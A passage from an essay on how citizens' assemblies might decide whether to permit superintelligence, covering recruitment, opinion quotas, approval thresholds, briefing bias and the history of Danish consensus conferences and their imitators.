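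Even so, a lottery among volunteers is harder for an organized group to dominate than an open meeting, because the group doesn't control who gets the invitations. When Barack Obama's White House invited the public to submit questions online and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalizing marijuana, apparently because of an organized campaign. An AI company could likewise urge its supporters to volunteer for an assembly, but only the few who had received an invitation could do so. Spada and Peixoto think that this resistance to organized minorities is a better defense of mini-publics than the claim that they represent everyone.

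### Quotas on opinions

Organizers who worry that one side volunteers more can set quotas on opinions directly. The energy panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* had quotas for political views and for concern about climate change, partly because earlier assemblies had often not accounted for political views and ended up unbalanced. In the evenly split example, organizers would reserve 50 seats for supporters of building superintelligence and 50 for opponents, which would remove the skew between them.

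To set such quotas, organizers need to know what the public thinks, which is hard when the answer depends on a poll's wording. Based on the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls, people who want companies to stop AI development could get either 12 seats or 30, so the choice of poll alone could decide a close vote.

Opinions are also easy to fake, because organizers can't check somebody's attitude to superintelligence as they can check their age. Suppose a pool has 300 supporters and 600 opponents, and each side gets 50 seats. A supporter has a 1 in 6 chance of selection and an opponent has a 1 in 12 chance, so an opponent who claims to be a supporter doubles their chance and, if selected, takes a seat from the other side. Gambhir and colleagues note that very unequal chances create this kind of incentive.

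Opinion quotas also don't make the people in each category typical of it. Supporters who volunteer may be much more committed than those who don't, and so less likely to change their minds. Quotas on traits less directly tied to the vote, such as past party support or general trust in technology companies, would be harder to exploit but would correct less of the skew. Some quota of this sort seems worth having when people feel strongly about the question, as long as the organizers publish it and the polls behind it before they send the invitations. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) uses two survey experiments to study how people judge whether a potential member represents them, which could help organizers choose the traits.

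### How many yes votes it should take

A panel can err by approving superintelligence when most of the public is against it, or by refusing when most of the public is in favor. Raising the number of votes needed for approval makes wrongful approval rarer and wrongful refusal more common. The table shows the chance that a panel of 100 approves under different rules, again assuming random selection and fixed opinions.

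| Votes needed | 45% of public in favor | 55% in favor | 70% in favor | 90% in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51) | 13% | 82% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Two-thirds (67) | Near zero | 1% | 78% | Over 99% |
| Near-unanimity (90) | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | 58% |

Under a simple majority rule, an assembly is about as likely to approve wrongly as to refuse wrongly when the public is closely divided. A two-thirds rule almost eliminates wrongful approval, but the assembly would refuse 99% of the time when 55% of the public is in favor. If near-unanimity were required, the assembly would often refuse even if nine people in ten wanted to go ahead.

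The majority an assembly should require depends on how much worse wrongful approval is than wrongful refusal. Suppose that either 45% or 55% of the public is in favor, and that both are equally likely beforehand. After a 51–49 vote for approval, the public is only about 1.5 times as likely to be in favor as against. After a 60–40 vote it is about 55 times as likely, and after a 67–33 vote about 900 times. Someone who thinks wrongful approval is a hundred times as bad as wrongful refusal should therefore want at least 62 votes out of 100, and someone who thinks it is a million times as bad should want at least 85.

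These thresholds may seem low given the stakes, but they depend on the panel being a random sample. A high threshold protects against a moderately skewed pool of volunteers. If 45% of the public is in favor and supporters volunteer twice as often as opponents, 62% of the pool will be in favor. A panel of 100 drawn from that pool would wrongly approve 99% of the time by simple majority, about 18% of the time under a two-thirds rule, and almost never if approval took 80 votes.

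Redman makes a similar case for the 80% threshold that many practitioners use. If 80% of the members support something, the sample could overstate support by nearly 30 points and most of the public would still be in favor. Spada and Peixoto reply that Redman treats members' opinions as fixed. If the people who would have raised the best objection never joined the panel, the other members might all agree because they never heard it, and a threshold at the end can't correct for that.

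Spada and Peixoto also criticize supermajorities because the pressure to agree can discourage real argument and put off members who expect to lose, and because a high threshold favors the status quo. I would count that last effect as a drawback for most policies, but it is arguably the reason to require a supermajority for a permission that nobody may be able to withdraw. Still, if approval takes 80 votes out of 100, 21 members can block something the other 79 want, and supporters outside the assembly would have good reason to resent that.

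The rule also has to cover members who abstain. If 45 vote yes, 30 vote no and 25 are unsure, approval is 60% among those who took a side but 45% of the whole panel. Many members might still be unsure about superintelligence after months of study. Counting yes votes as a share of all seats would treat their doubt as a reason not to proceed. Whatever the threshold, asking repeatedly makes it more likely that a yes will occur by chance.

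### How often assemblies agree

Climate assemblies have regularly reached the 80% or 90% support that a supermajority rule might require. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) collected recommendations from ten national assemblies in Europe and one run by the European Union. Among the 306 recommendations with known approval rates, average support was 93%. Three-quarters had more than 90% support, and nine-tenths had more than 70%.

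Kyi and colleagues cite these figures as typical of mini-publics, but Lage and colleagues counted only measures to cut consumption, such as discouraging flights or limiting advertising. They dropped the few proposals that won less than half the vote, counted the Austrian and Luxembourg recommendations as having about 100% support because those assemblies worked by consensus, and left out unsure votes in the British assembly. All of this raises the average. Members were also mostly voting on proposals that their own assembly had developed, so they had had time to drop or soften the divisive ones.

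A vote to adopt a report can also hide disagreement with its recommendations. In 2023, after 27 days of meetings, more than 92% of the members of a French assembly on the end of life voted to adopt a report recommending that France lift its ban on assisted dying. According to World Politics Review's *Citizens' Assemblies Could Be Democracy's Best Hope*, the yes votes included many members who still opposed assisted dying. They may have thought the report described the debate fairly, which is a good reason to adopt it but doesn't mean they consented to assisted dying. An assembly on superintelligence would need a separate vote on whether to permit it.

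### The Irish recruitment failure

Ireland's assembly decided everything by a simple majority of the members present and voting. In January 2018 it spent a weekend on how the country should run referendums. The market research company RED C had just recruited thirteen of the members as replacements. Its interviewers were supposed to knock on doors at random, but one interviewer had found seven of the thirteen by phone, through friends and family.

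The assembly's staff discovered this through a random check of the recruitment, according to its *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*. RED C audited its earlier work and found no other cases. The seven took no further part, but they had already voted, and the chair, Mary Laffoy, announced that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. On one of them, whether to spread voting over several days, 51% had voted in favor. A few invalid votes can reverse a result that close. If 100 members split 52–48 and seven of the yes votes are invalid, the true result is 45–48.

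A higher threshold would have made it much harder for seven votes to turn a minority into an approval, although seven votes can still decide any result close to the threshold. Nothing suggests that the recruiter wanted to influence the outcome. In a decision on superintelligence, somebody might, and a single recruiter who could fill seven seats would be very useful to either side. The Irish check worked because the staff, as well as the contractor, investigated how members were recruited, but it came after the vote. An assembly with the power to authorize superintelligence should have independent auditors check every member before the first meeting and again before the last.

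The seven had attended only that one weekend, months after the assembly finished its work on abortion, but opponents of repeal could still use their recruitment as an argument. The Pro Life Campaign demanded a full audit of the recruitment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*. Members of the Irish parliament got into a shouting match over the affair, and TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* records a call to postpone the referendum.

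## Who sets the question and chooses the experts

Organizers have to write the question, prepare the briefing and invite the witnesses, and each of these choices makes some verdicts more likely than others. An organizer could bias a decision on superintelligence this way without breaking a rule, or even without meaning to. Such bias is harder to detect than a recruiter filling seats with friends, which auditors can check.

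The table shows who makes the main choices. The middle column draws on *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020), which compared ten mini-public projects on energy and the environment. The last column comes from *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) and describes the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut the country's emissions.

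| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who made it in the French convention |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The authority that commissions the panel | The prime minister |
| Topics and format | Organizers, with an oversight board or the authority | A governance committee, with changes by members |
| Briefing materials | Organizers, sometimes with a board checking them | Organizers |
| Witnesses | Organizers or the board; members choose some in longer processes | The governance committee |
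| Running the discussion | Facilitators | Facilitators |
| Drafting | Members, with help | Members, with facilitators and technical and legal advisers |
| Voting rules | Organizers | The governance committee |

Danish consensus conferences are an important exception, because their lay members choose the questions and the experts.

### How much steering works

Roberts and colleagues cite research suggesting that the information members receive affects their opinions more than any other part of the process. Even a single event may change people's views on AI substantially. In March 2026, before and after a public event at Harvard University, 89 attendees estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. These people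 had chosen to attend and were already very worried, so a random sample might react differently.

Discussion among people who have heard an issue presented in different ways can weaken the influence of whoever presents it. In an experiment published in 2003, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles about campaign finance reform, which presented it either as a question of free speech or as a question of curbing special interests. The articles pulled readers' opinions in different directions, and talking with others who had read the same article did not change this. When a discussion group included readers of both articles, the articles no longer had this effect.

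This is only partly reassuring, since members of an assembly normally get the same briefing book and hear the same witnesses, much like the groups in which discussion didn't help. Members do bring outside opinions, and most people have heard something about AI. Organizers could also copy the mixed groups by giving half the members one side's briefing and half the other's, then seating them together.

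### What the French organizers controlled

The French prime minister called the convention "co-construction" but did not explain who would do what. Thirty researchers observed it and found that the organizers had a great deal of influence.

The governance committee divided the subject into housing, work, transport, food and consumption. These topics all concern energy demand, so the members hardly discussed supply, including the future of nuclear power. The committee also chose the experts, often without explaining why, and didn't consistently separate academics from advocates. Members asked for particular experts and sometimes didn't get them. Experts who disagreed took turns to speak but couldn't challenge each other's evidence. One of the committee's co-chairs also appeared as an expert.

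Members learned the voting rules a few hours before the final votes. They had to vote on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, though many wanted to vote on each measure separately. A member could reject one measure only by rejecting everything else in its block. Forty-three blocks passed, 42 of them with at least 85% of the vote. Giraudet and colleagues think voting in blocks helped produce these majorities.

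The members also defied the organizers. The committee had planned for them to discuss the carbon tax, and in the first session 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. But a few members angrily interrupted a session with economists to say they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention never returned to the subject, and 57% of those voting at the end favored a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase. Members went beyond what the prime minister had asked for by proposing to make ecocide a crime.

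Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members kept their freedom of choice and remained responsible for the results. The carbon tax episode supports this, though it also suggests a few angry members can steer an assembly as effectively as its organizers. Of 63 members surveyed at the end, 27 said outside experts had proposed measures they hadn't thought of, and only seven said the same of the governance committee. But the committee probably influenced members most through what it left out, which they would have found hard to report in a survey. An assembly on superintelligence could likewise spend months on safety rules without hearing the case for building narrower AI systems instead.

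The French members also voted without knowing whether their measures together would meet the government's target of a 40% cut in emissions. They had only rough ratings of individual measures, which arrived a few days before the vote. The equivalent for superintelligence would be voting on a set of safeguards before anyone had estimated how much danger would remain with all of them in place.

### Finding the witnesses

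Even organizers with no agenda may struggle to assemble a balanced set of witnesses. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in different Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014, with 47 members in all. Each jury was supposed to hear from one neutral witness, two supporters and two opponents. The organizers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the oversight board who stepped in because they could find nobody else. All seven were men. The organizers had invited several women, but none could attend.

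The juries were a research project with no power over wind farms, which may have discouraged some people from testifying. An assembly that could authorize superintelligence would attract plenty of volunteers, but many of the most eager would represent companies or campaigns. Neutral witnesses would be harder to find. Even in the wind farm juries, jurors and other witnesses doubted that the neutral witness was neutral, and there was no one to cross-examine him.

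All seven witnesses disliked the debate between supporters and opponents, mostly because the subject had more than two sides. Superintelligence does too. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants ten more years of safety research would both appear as opponents, though the second might eventually vote to build it. The witnesses also tended to trust their own evidence and doubt everyone else's. The organizers had asked to see the witnesses' slides beforehand, but no witness sent any.

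### When the experts disagree

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. A 2023 survey asked them for the probability that it would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

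Organizers can brief members on this by giving each side equal time, or by giving each view time in proportion to the number of experts who hold it. The two methods can produce similar briefings. In the same survey, according to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If organizers called ten witnesses and divided them at that 10% threshold, equal time would mean five on each side, and proportional time would mean about four who saw at least that much risk and six who saw less.

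The difference is much larger if the organizers choose the most committed person on each side. Suppose one witness puts the risk at 0%, another puts it at 70%, and each gets equal time. A member who averages the two ends up at 35%, seven times the median researcher's estimate. A proportional briefing would spend most of its time on researchers whose estimates fall in between.

Proportional time also depends on who counts as an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work, but this doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting. In a tournament that Kauk cites, superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions, gave estimates that differed from the specialists' by roughly a factor of ten. An organizer could therefore get a lower or higher estimate by choosing which group to treat as the experts.

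The choice of scenario matters too. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A briefing book could accurately print either figure. The rapid scenario involves AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, so its 10% estimate is more relevant to an assembly on superintelligence.

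An accurate briefing may also look biased. The same survey included a question about the chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median answer was 62% and the public's was 35%. If members start out less worried than the experts, even a fair briefing would probably make them more worried, and the companies could cite the change as evidence of manipulation.

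Organizers should give members the full range of expert estimates, each expert's own uncertainty, and the exact questions that produced the estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from the individual experts' uncertainty. The exact wording matters because even specialists can misdescribe a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed a question that asked people to predict other people's judgments, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed the error.

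Members will presumably also ask chatbots. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. A member who consulted several would think that experts roughly agree. The answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and depend partly on how the models were trained by their developers, some of whom would be the companies asking for permission.

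### Evidence that members cannot see

A company that applied to build superintelligence would hold the test results, the training methods and the unreleased models, and would have a strong interest in what assembly members saw. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous. They based that judgment largely on what the company had chosen to do and disclose, and assembly members would often have to do the same.

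Some evidence is also too dangerous to share. A full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help others do the same, and anything shown to 100 members and their facilitators could easily leak.

If building superintelligence is illegal until the members permit it, they can refuse until they see evidence that it is safe, so withholding that evidence does relatively little harm. Withholding evidence of danger is worse, because the members might approve something they would otherwise have rejected. The law would therefore have to make companies give independent examiners all relevant evidence, including failed tests. The examiners could then tell the members what a model was able to do without explaining how. American courts do something similar under the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge approve a summary in place of classified documents.

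The members would still have to trust the examiners, so Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply inside the assembly too. Letting members choose the examiners from a list of qualified people would help. A few members could also get security clearance and read the originals, but the rest would have to trust those few.

### Three ways to ask the question

Suppose an assembly of 100 has finished deliberating. Forty members would allow superintelligence, 40 would refuse it whatever the safeguards, and 20 would allow it only under a set of conditions called X. The table shows how they might vote on three versions of the question if approval requires 51 votes.

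| Question | Yes | No | What the assembly has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it be built? | 40 | 60 | Building stays illegal |
| May it be built if conditions X are met? | 60 | 40 | Building becomes legal once somebody certifies that X is met |
| Should the ban stay? | 50 | 50 | There is no majority for keeping the ban, so it may lapse |

Nobody changes their mind between the three votes. The 20 conditional members vote no on the first question because it offers no conditions. They vote yes on the second, and so do the 40 who would have allowed superintelligence anyway. On the third, ten of the conditional members vote to keep the ban until X is met, and the other ten vote against it because they don't want a permanent ban.

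Under the second question, much of the power passes to whoever writes the conditions and whoever certifies that they have been met. If X included a scientific consensus on safety, a member who thought scientists would never reach one could vote yes without expecting anyone to build superintelligence. The developer could still announce that 60% of the assembly had approved. To prevent this, the law could treat a conditional yes as provisional and require a second vote after members had seen the evidence that X was met.

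The third question is especially risky with a supermajority rule. If a yes requires 67 votes, the ban could lapse even though 66 members wanted to keep it. A threshold meant to prevent reckless approval would then let 34 people permit building. The law should set the number of votes needed to permit building, and apply that number however the ballot is worded.

"The ban" may also cover more than members realize. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing model, took about four times that many. Some members might vote to lift such a ban to get better ordinary AI, without meaning to permit superintelligence.

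### Making it harder to steer

Roberts and colleagues rank letting members call their own witnesses as the best option in principle. In South Australia in 2016, a jury of 50 people considered the nuclear industry and picked witnesses from a list of 85 who had made submissions to an official inquiry. A second jury of 350 chose from 200 candidates, 160 suggested by a group of interested organizations and 40 added by the jurors. However, members may not know at first whom they need to hear, or may pick people they already agree with. They would probably choose better after a few days of evidence. An assembly on superintelligence would also need the power to compel testimony, since a company could otherwise refuse to send the engineers whom members most wanted to question.

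Opposing teams could write the briefing together, with each side answering the other's claims in print. This would expose errors that a single author might miss, and cross-examination would fix the problem seen in France, where experts spoke in turn. But the better-funded team would have an advantage. One witness in Scotland complained that industry groups could produce slick presentations that voluntary groups couldn't match, and the gap between an AI company and its critics would be far wider. Public funding for the weaker side would narrow that gap. There should also be more than two teams, because there are many positions to represent.

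Oversight boards can catch obvious bias, but someone has to choose their members. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organizers choose experts or the people who oversee them. In France, three guarantors oversaw the convention's impartiality, and one of them also advised its members. A board split equally between developers and their critics would be harder to capture but might deadlock over every witness. Organizers could avoid deadlock by drawing some witnesses by lot from a published list of experts, though the two sides would still have to agree on the list.

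Publishing the briefing books, the testimony and the reasons for each invitation would let outsiders look for bias before the vote. Witnesses might also be more careful if their rivals could check what they said. The French convention broadcast some of its full sessions but kept group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session on, to protect members from outside pressure. That division seems sensible because members need some privacy to change their minds, but the evidence they hear should be public unless it is actually dangerous. Instructions to facilitators should be public on the same terms, including instructions to any AI facilitators, which can have biases of their own.

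Parallel panels are the only one of these safeguards that would measure how much the briefing mattered. Organizers would draw several panels in the same way, have the developer's team lead the briefing for some and its critics lead it for others, and compare the votes. The Scottish project ran three juries, but it couldn't test the effect of the briefing because its organizers tried to give them all the same witnesses and the towns differed in their experience of wind farms.

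With one panel of 100 for each briefing, a gap of up to 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Using five panels for each would lower that threshold to about 6 points, or somewhat more because members of a panel influence one another. A larger gap would mean that the briefing was changing the verdict. If the panels given the developer's briefing approved superintelligence and those given the critics' briefing refused it, the law should count the result as a refusal, because the approval would have depended on who wrote the briefing.

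## Danish consensus conferences: procedure and effect on law

Denmark began letting lay members choose the questions and the experts in 1987, at a consensus conference on gene technology. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the country had held more than 20 such conferences by 2011. Their documented effect on the law is smaller than their reputation abroad suggests, although there is good evidence for one case. A House of Lords committee praised Denmark's approach in 2000, and in 2007 the British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote that the conferences had directly influenced decisions in parliament.

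### How the Board of Technology began

Danes argued a good deal about biotechnology and information technology in the 1980s. In 1986 parliament set up a temporary body, Teknologinævnet, known in English as the Danish Board of Technology. A permanent board replaced it in 1995. The Board's job was to inform public debate about technology and give parliament assessments and ideas to act on, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* published by EPTA, a European network of technology assessment bodies.

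Gene technology was an obvious first subject because it was one of the controversies that had led to the Board's creation. The 1987 conference covered its use in industry and agriculture. By 1988 the Board had 23 million kroner to spend on public education and assessment in biotechnology, and some of this paid for local study circles run by adult education associations.

The Board faced opposition from the start. On 2 December 1988, the Danish parliament debated a bill from the anti-tax Progress Party to abolish it (Folketinget, 1988). The party's speaker accused the Board of frightening people with misinformation. One of the bill's sponsors, a Mr Behnke, chaired the Board, and another member of parliament recalled that he had been pressing for a larger Board budget only that summer. All the other parties that spoke opposed the bill. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, admitted that he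 had never been enthusiastic about the Board, but the governing parties had agreed to improve it instead of closing it.

### From recruitment to final report

The Open University notes that the method came from American medicine, where panels made up mostly of professionals judged medical treatments. The Board's main change was to fill the panels with lay people. In *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, Andersen and Jæger (1999) describe the democratic assumption behind this, that a dialogue with citizens about technology policy is both possible and necessary.

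The Board recruited a panel of 12 to 16 people, taking account of their social backgrounds. It appointed a planning committee of about six to eight professionals from different fields to keep the project balanced. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) reports that a science journalist often wrote the introductory material, which the committee had to accept before the panel received it.

The panel then met for two preparatory weekends. Members learned the basics, wrote the questions they wanted answered and chose experts from a list suggested by the planning committee. The committee could still affect the outcome by leaving somebody off the list, but writing the questions gave members more control over the agenda than the French climate convention gave its members.

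According to the Context Institute, the experts included scientists with widely different views, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of interest groups. Each wrote a statement in everyday language that addressed the panel's questions.

The conference itself usually lasted three days and was open to the press and the public. The experts presented their answers and the panel questioned them. The members withdrew to write their report, often working through the night, and read it aloud the next morning. The experts could then correct factual errors but could not change the conclusions. The Board sent the finished report to members of parliament.

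The rule that experts may correct errors seems sensible for a subject with settled facts, but it would be harder to apply to superintelligence. If a panel wrote that nobody knows how to control such a system, one expert might call this a factual error and another the most important fact in the report. The rule would need to let experts publish a note disputing a statement without requiring the panel to change the statement.

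### Food irradiation

In May 1989 a panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and make food last longer. Parliament afterwards adopted a policy against irradiating anything except dried spices, and supporters of consensus conferences often cite this as a success.

The order of events doesn't show that the panel caused the policy. Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om administration af De Europæiske Fællesskabers retsakter* (1990), a committee report on European food rules, records an objection made in April 1990 by members of the Socialist People's Party. They complained that a new bill might indirectly approve food treatments, such as irradiation, that were "not permitted in Denmark" at the time. If the prohibition was older than the conference, parliament only kept the existing law, and it might have done so without the panel.

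The policy may also have been a mistake. The European Environment Agency published a review of 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. The review accepted only four of these claims, including the one about food irradiation. On that view, the Danish panel helped keep out a useful technology. The harm from such a mistake was fairly small, since Danes could preserve food in other ways and parliament could reverse the policy later.

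After the 1987 conference, Parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research program, but it is similarly unclear whether the panel caused that decision.

### Genetic testing

The best evidence of influence comes from a second conference in 1989, on uses of knowledge from mapping the human genome. The panel met from 1 to 3 November at Christiansborg, the parliament building, and its conclusions appear in Teknologinævnet's 32-page *Consensus Conference on the Application of Knowledge* (1989).

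In January 1991, four members of the Socialist People's Party proposed that parliament instruct the government to ban genetic tests in hiring and in the sale of pensions and insurance. Their motion, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test* (1991), cites the conference as one of its inspirations and notes that a recent report by the Council of Ethics, an advisory body on medical technology, had revived the debate. The motion largely repeated a failed one from the previous year's session.

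The Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre and two smaller parties opposed the motion in committee. They pointed out that nobody in Denmark was using genetic tests for these purposes or planned to do so soon, according to the committee's report to Folketinget. The motion passed on 25 April 1991 with votes from the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Christian People's Party.

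Turning the resolution into law took years. The government introduced a bill in April 1992, but parliament ran out of time before the summer. The government tried again that October with Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om forbud mod anvendelse af genetiske tests ved ansættelser* (1992). According to the bill's notes, employers objected to the idea altogether, and insurers thought a ban unnecessary. The main trade union confederation saw a need for a law but worried that it would conflict with workplace safety rules, since tests might also reveal which workers a chemical was likely to harm.

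At a hearing in May 1993, participants broadly agreed that information from a genetic test could not be neatly separated from other health information. The labor ministry then appointed a committee on genetic tests, Gentestudvalget, and told it that banning a single method made little sense. The committee proposed rules on employers' use of health information in general. In the May 1995 debate on the resulting bill, a speaker whose party had helped pass the 1991 resolution supported the bill but said it was some distance from the original (Folketinget 1995). Parliament passed the employment rules in 1996 and separate rules for insurance in 1997.

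The conference's effect on the law was documented but indirect. The politicians who proposed the ban said in writing that the conference had influenced them. The panel helped put the subject on parliament's agenda, and then ministries, unions, employers and another committee spent five years changing what parliament would do about it. The Socialist People's Party might have proposed a ban without the conference, given the Council of Ethics report. Gentestudvalget's short history of the law begins with the 1991 vote and doesn't mention the lay panel.

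### How much influence the conferences had overall

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, find it very hard to identify consensus conference recommendations that went directly into Danish policy. They accept that the Board may have had wider influence through its other activities. The genetic testing case fits this finding, since what parliament eventually passed came from several sources and differed from the first proposal.

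A panel can tell politicians about public concerns but can't make them discuss those concerns, which sometimes made little impression on parliament. A panel of 14 considered genetically modified food in March 1999. *Listened to, but not heard!* finds that in the parliamentary debates on the subject in 2002 and 2015, members did not consider some of the public's main concerns, in particular that such foods seemed unnatural.

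*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) combined a postal survey of members of parliament with in-depth interviews and an opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that lay participation can help elected institutions assess a technology but shouldn't replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate. Surveys like this are good evidence of how politicians regarded the conferences but weaker evidence of changes in the law, because a politician may sincerely credit a panel with a view that they already held.

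### Why the advice got a hearing

The Board had close ties to parliament. The parliamentary research committee helped run the genome conference, so some of the politicians who might act on the report were involved before the panel had written it. The open hearings and the clear result in the panel's report gave journalists something to cover.

The conferences also drew on a Danish tradition of public education that Horst and Irwin trace to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician. Grundtvig devised the folk high schools, which taught through discussion and were meant to turn peasants and workers into a people with a shared sense of the common good. He thought that farmers understood practical life better than scholars did. Starting in the late 1960s, left-wing critics of technology took up this idea and argued that only lay people could judge a technology from the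 standpoint of society as a whole, because every expert was attached to a field.

Many Danes were therefore ready to take a lay panel seriously. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, claims that these panels have "large political credibility", which a single academic can never get. Klüver was a senior figure at the Board, so he had reason to think well of the panels. But Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, also find that Denmark's inclusive political system made room for them in a way that the French and American systems did not.

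The Danish panels had no power to permit or forbid a technology. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes consensus conferences as a complement to existing democratic decisions, and parliament could ignore a panel's report without legal consequence. A biotechnology company had little reason to bribe or harass 14 people whose conclusions it could later contest in parliament. The Danish record therefore provides almost no evidence about how lay members would cope if their decisions could open or close an industry.

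### Whether seeking consensus hides disagreement

A panel that has to produce a joint report may cover up differences. Horst and Irwin discuss this criticism by citing the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics, and the sociologist Brian Wynne, who objects to using public dialogue to prevent later controversy. In a 2007 report for the European Commission, Wynne and Ulrike Felt asked why consensus should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people still disagree.

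Horst and Irwin call the suspected result "false consensusness", but they don't conclude that the Danish conferences produced it. They focus more on what seeking agreement does for a country, and argue that its most important function in Denmark was to act out an ideal of the nation in which ordinary people decide together how to live. That may be a good reason to hold a conference, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a public has consented to superintelligence.

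If 90% of the public supports a proposal and organizers draw 14 people at random, the chance that all 14 already support it is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. A panel that regularly agrees on divisive questions must therefore be persuading its members, softening its wording or wearing down the people who disagree. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes the ideal as agreement reached without majority voting or negotiation, which would mean persuasion. But a finished report looks much the same whichever of the three produced the agreement.

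The usual reply is that panels could record minority views in the report. This helps members who are determined to dissent, but it helps less when someone has doubts at two in the morning and 13 tired people are waiting to finish a paragraph. Blok notes that no records of the panels' private discussions exist, so outsiders can't find out how often this happened.

Blok offers a better defense of the method, arguing that the public hearings expose disagreement among the experts. At a four-day conference in May 2003, environmental economists had to defend their methods to a lay panel while other experts attacked them. The economists did rather badly, largely, Blok thinks, because they didn't reflect on the values built into their work. AI researchers who assured a panel that a risk was acceptable could expect similar questioning, since what counts as acceptable isn't a technical matter.

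The Danish Council of Ethics, an advisory body, aimed for consensus, but its members often failed to agree, and many of its recommendations set out where they differed. Politicians usually disregarded its advice even when the members agreed, so unanimity doesn't seem to have given it much influence.

If a panel could authorize superintelligence, a consensus rule would give every member a veto and put strong pressure on the last holdout. A secret ballot on whether to grant permission, with the count published, would be better. Members could still write a joint report explaining the arguments, with dissenters drafting their own section.

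### The end of state funding

In his New Year's speech in 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" as a threat to free popular debate. Three weeks later, his government published a list of expert committees to close, including the Board of Technology. The government treated the Board as another expert body, although it had spent 15 years helping ordinary people question experts. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, it had last held a consensus conference in 2005, as part of a European project with outside funding, and had no plans for another.

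State funding ended around 2011, and the public Board was abolished in 2012. EPTA links this to "block politics", the Danish term for a sharp division between left and right, which had reduced cooperation across parliament and, as a result, demand for independent assessments. Parliament had also been asking for far fewer hearings.

A government could just as easily defund an authorizing body that depended on an annual grant, but if it wanted superintelligence built, it would still have to repeal the ban openly.

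The Danish Board of Technology Foundation, a nonprofit that earns its income from projects, took over the Board's work in June 2012. Its early plans assumed a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, mostly from clients such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. It still advises politicians and organizes public deliberation, including the international World Wide Views meetings, and it now also works on subjects where technology matters less. Because clients now pay for the projects, the foundation adopted rules to limit their influence on the work. Those rules would be much harder to uphold if the client were an AI company seeking permission to build superintelligence.

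## Consensus conferences on biotechnology and nanotechnology outside Denmark

Other countries copied the Danish method in the 1990s, mostly to deal with genetically modified (GM) food. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) lists 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999, ten of them on genetic modification in food and farming. The Danish Board of Technology wanted lay people to examine a technology before the main decisions about it were made, but most of the other countries started in or after 1996, when GM crops first reached the world market in bulk. Marris and Joly think governments took up the method to get out of a controversy that their usual procedures couldn't settle.

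### Britain: a sponsor hoping for support

Staff at London's Science Museum proposed Britain's first consensus conference, held in 1994 on plant biotechnology, and a public research council paid for it. Levidow (2007) reports in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* that the council was reluctant until it decided GM crops were "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. It hoped the event would increase support by improving public understanding. Two members of the steering committee tried and failed to keep groups they considered extreme off the list of experts.

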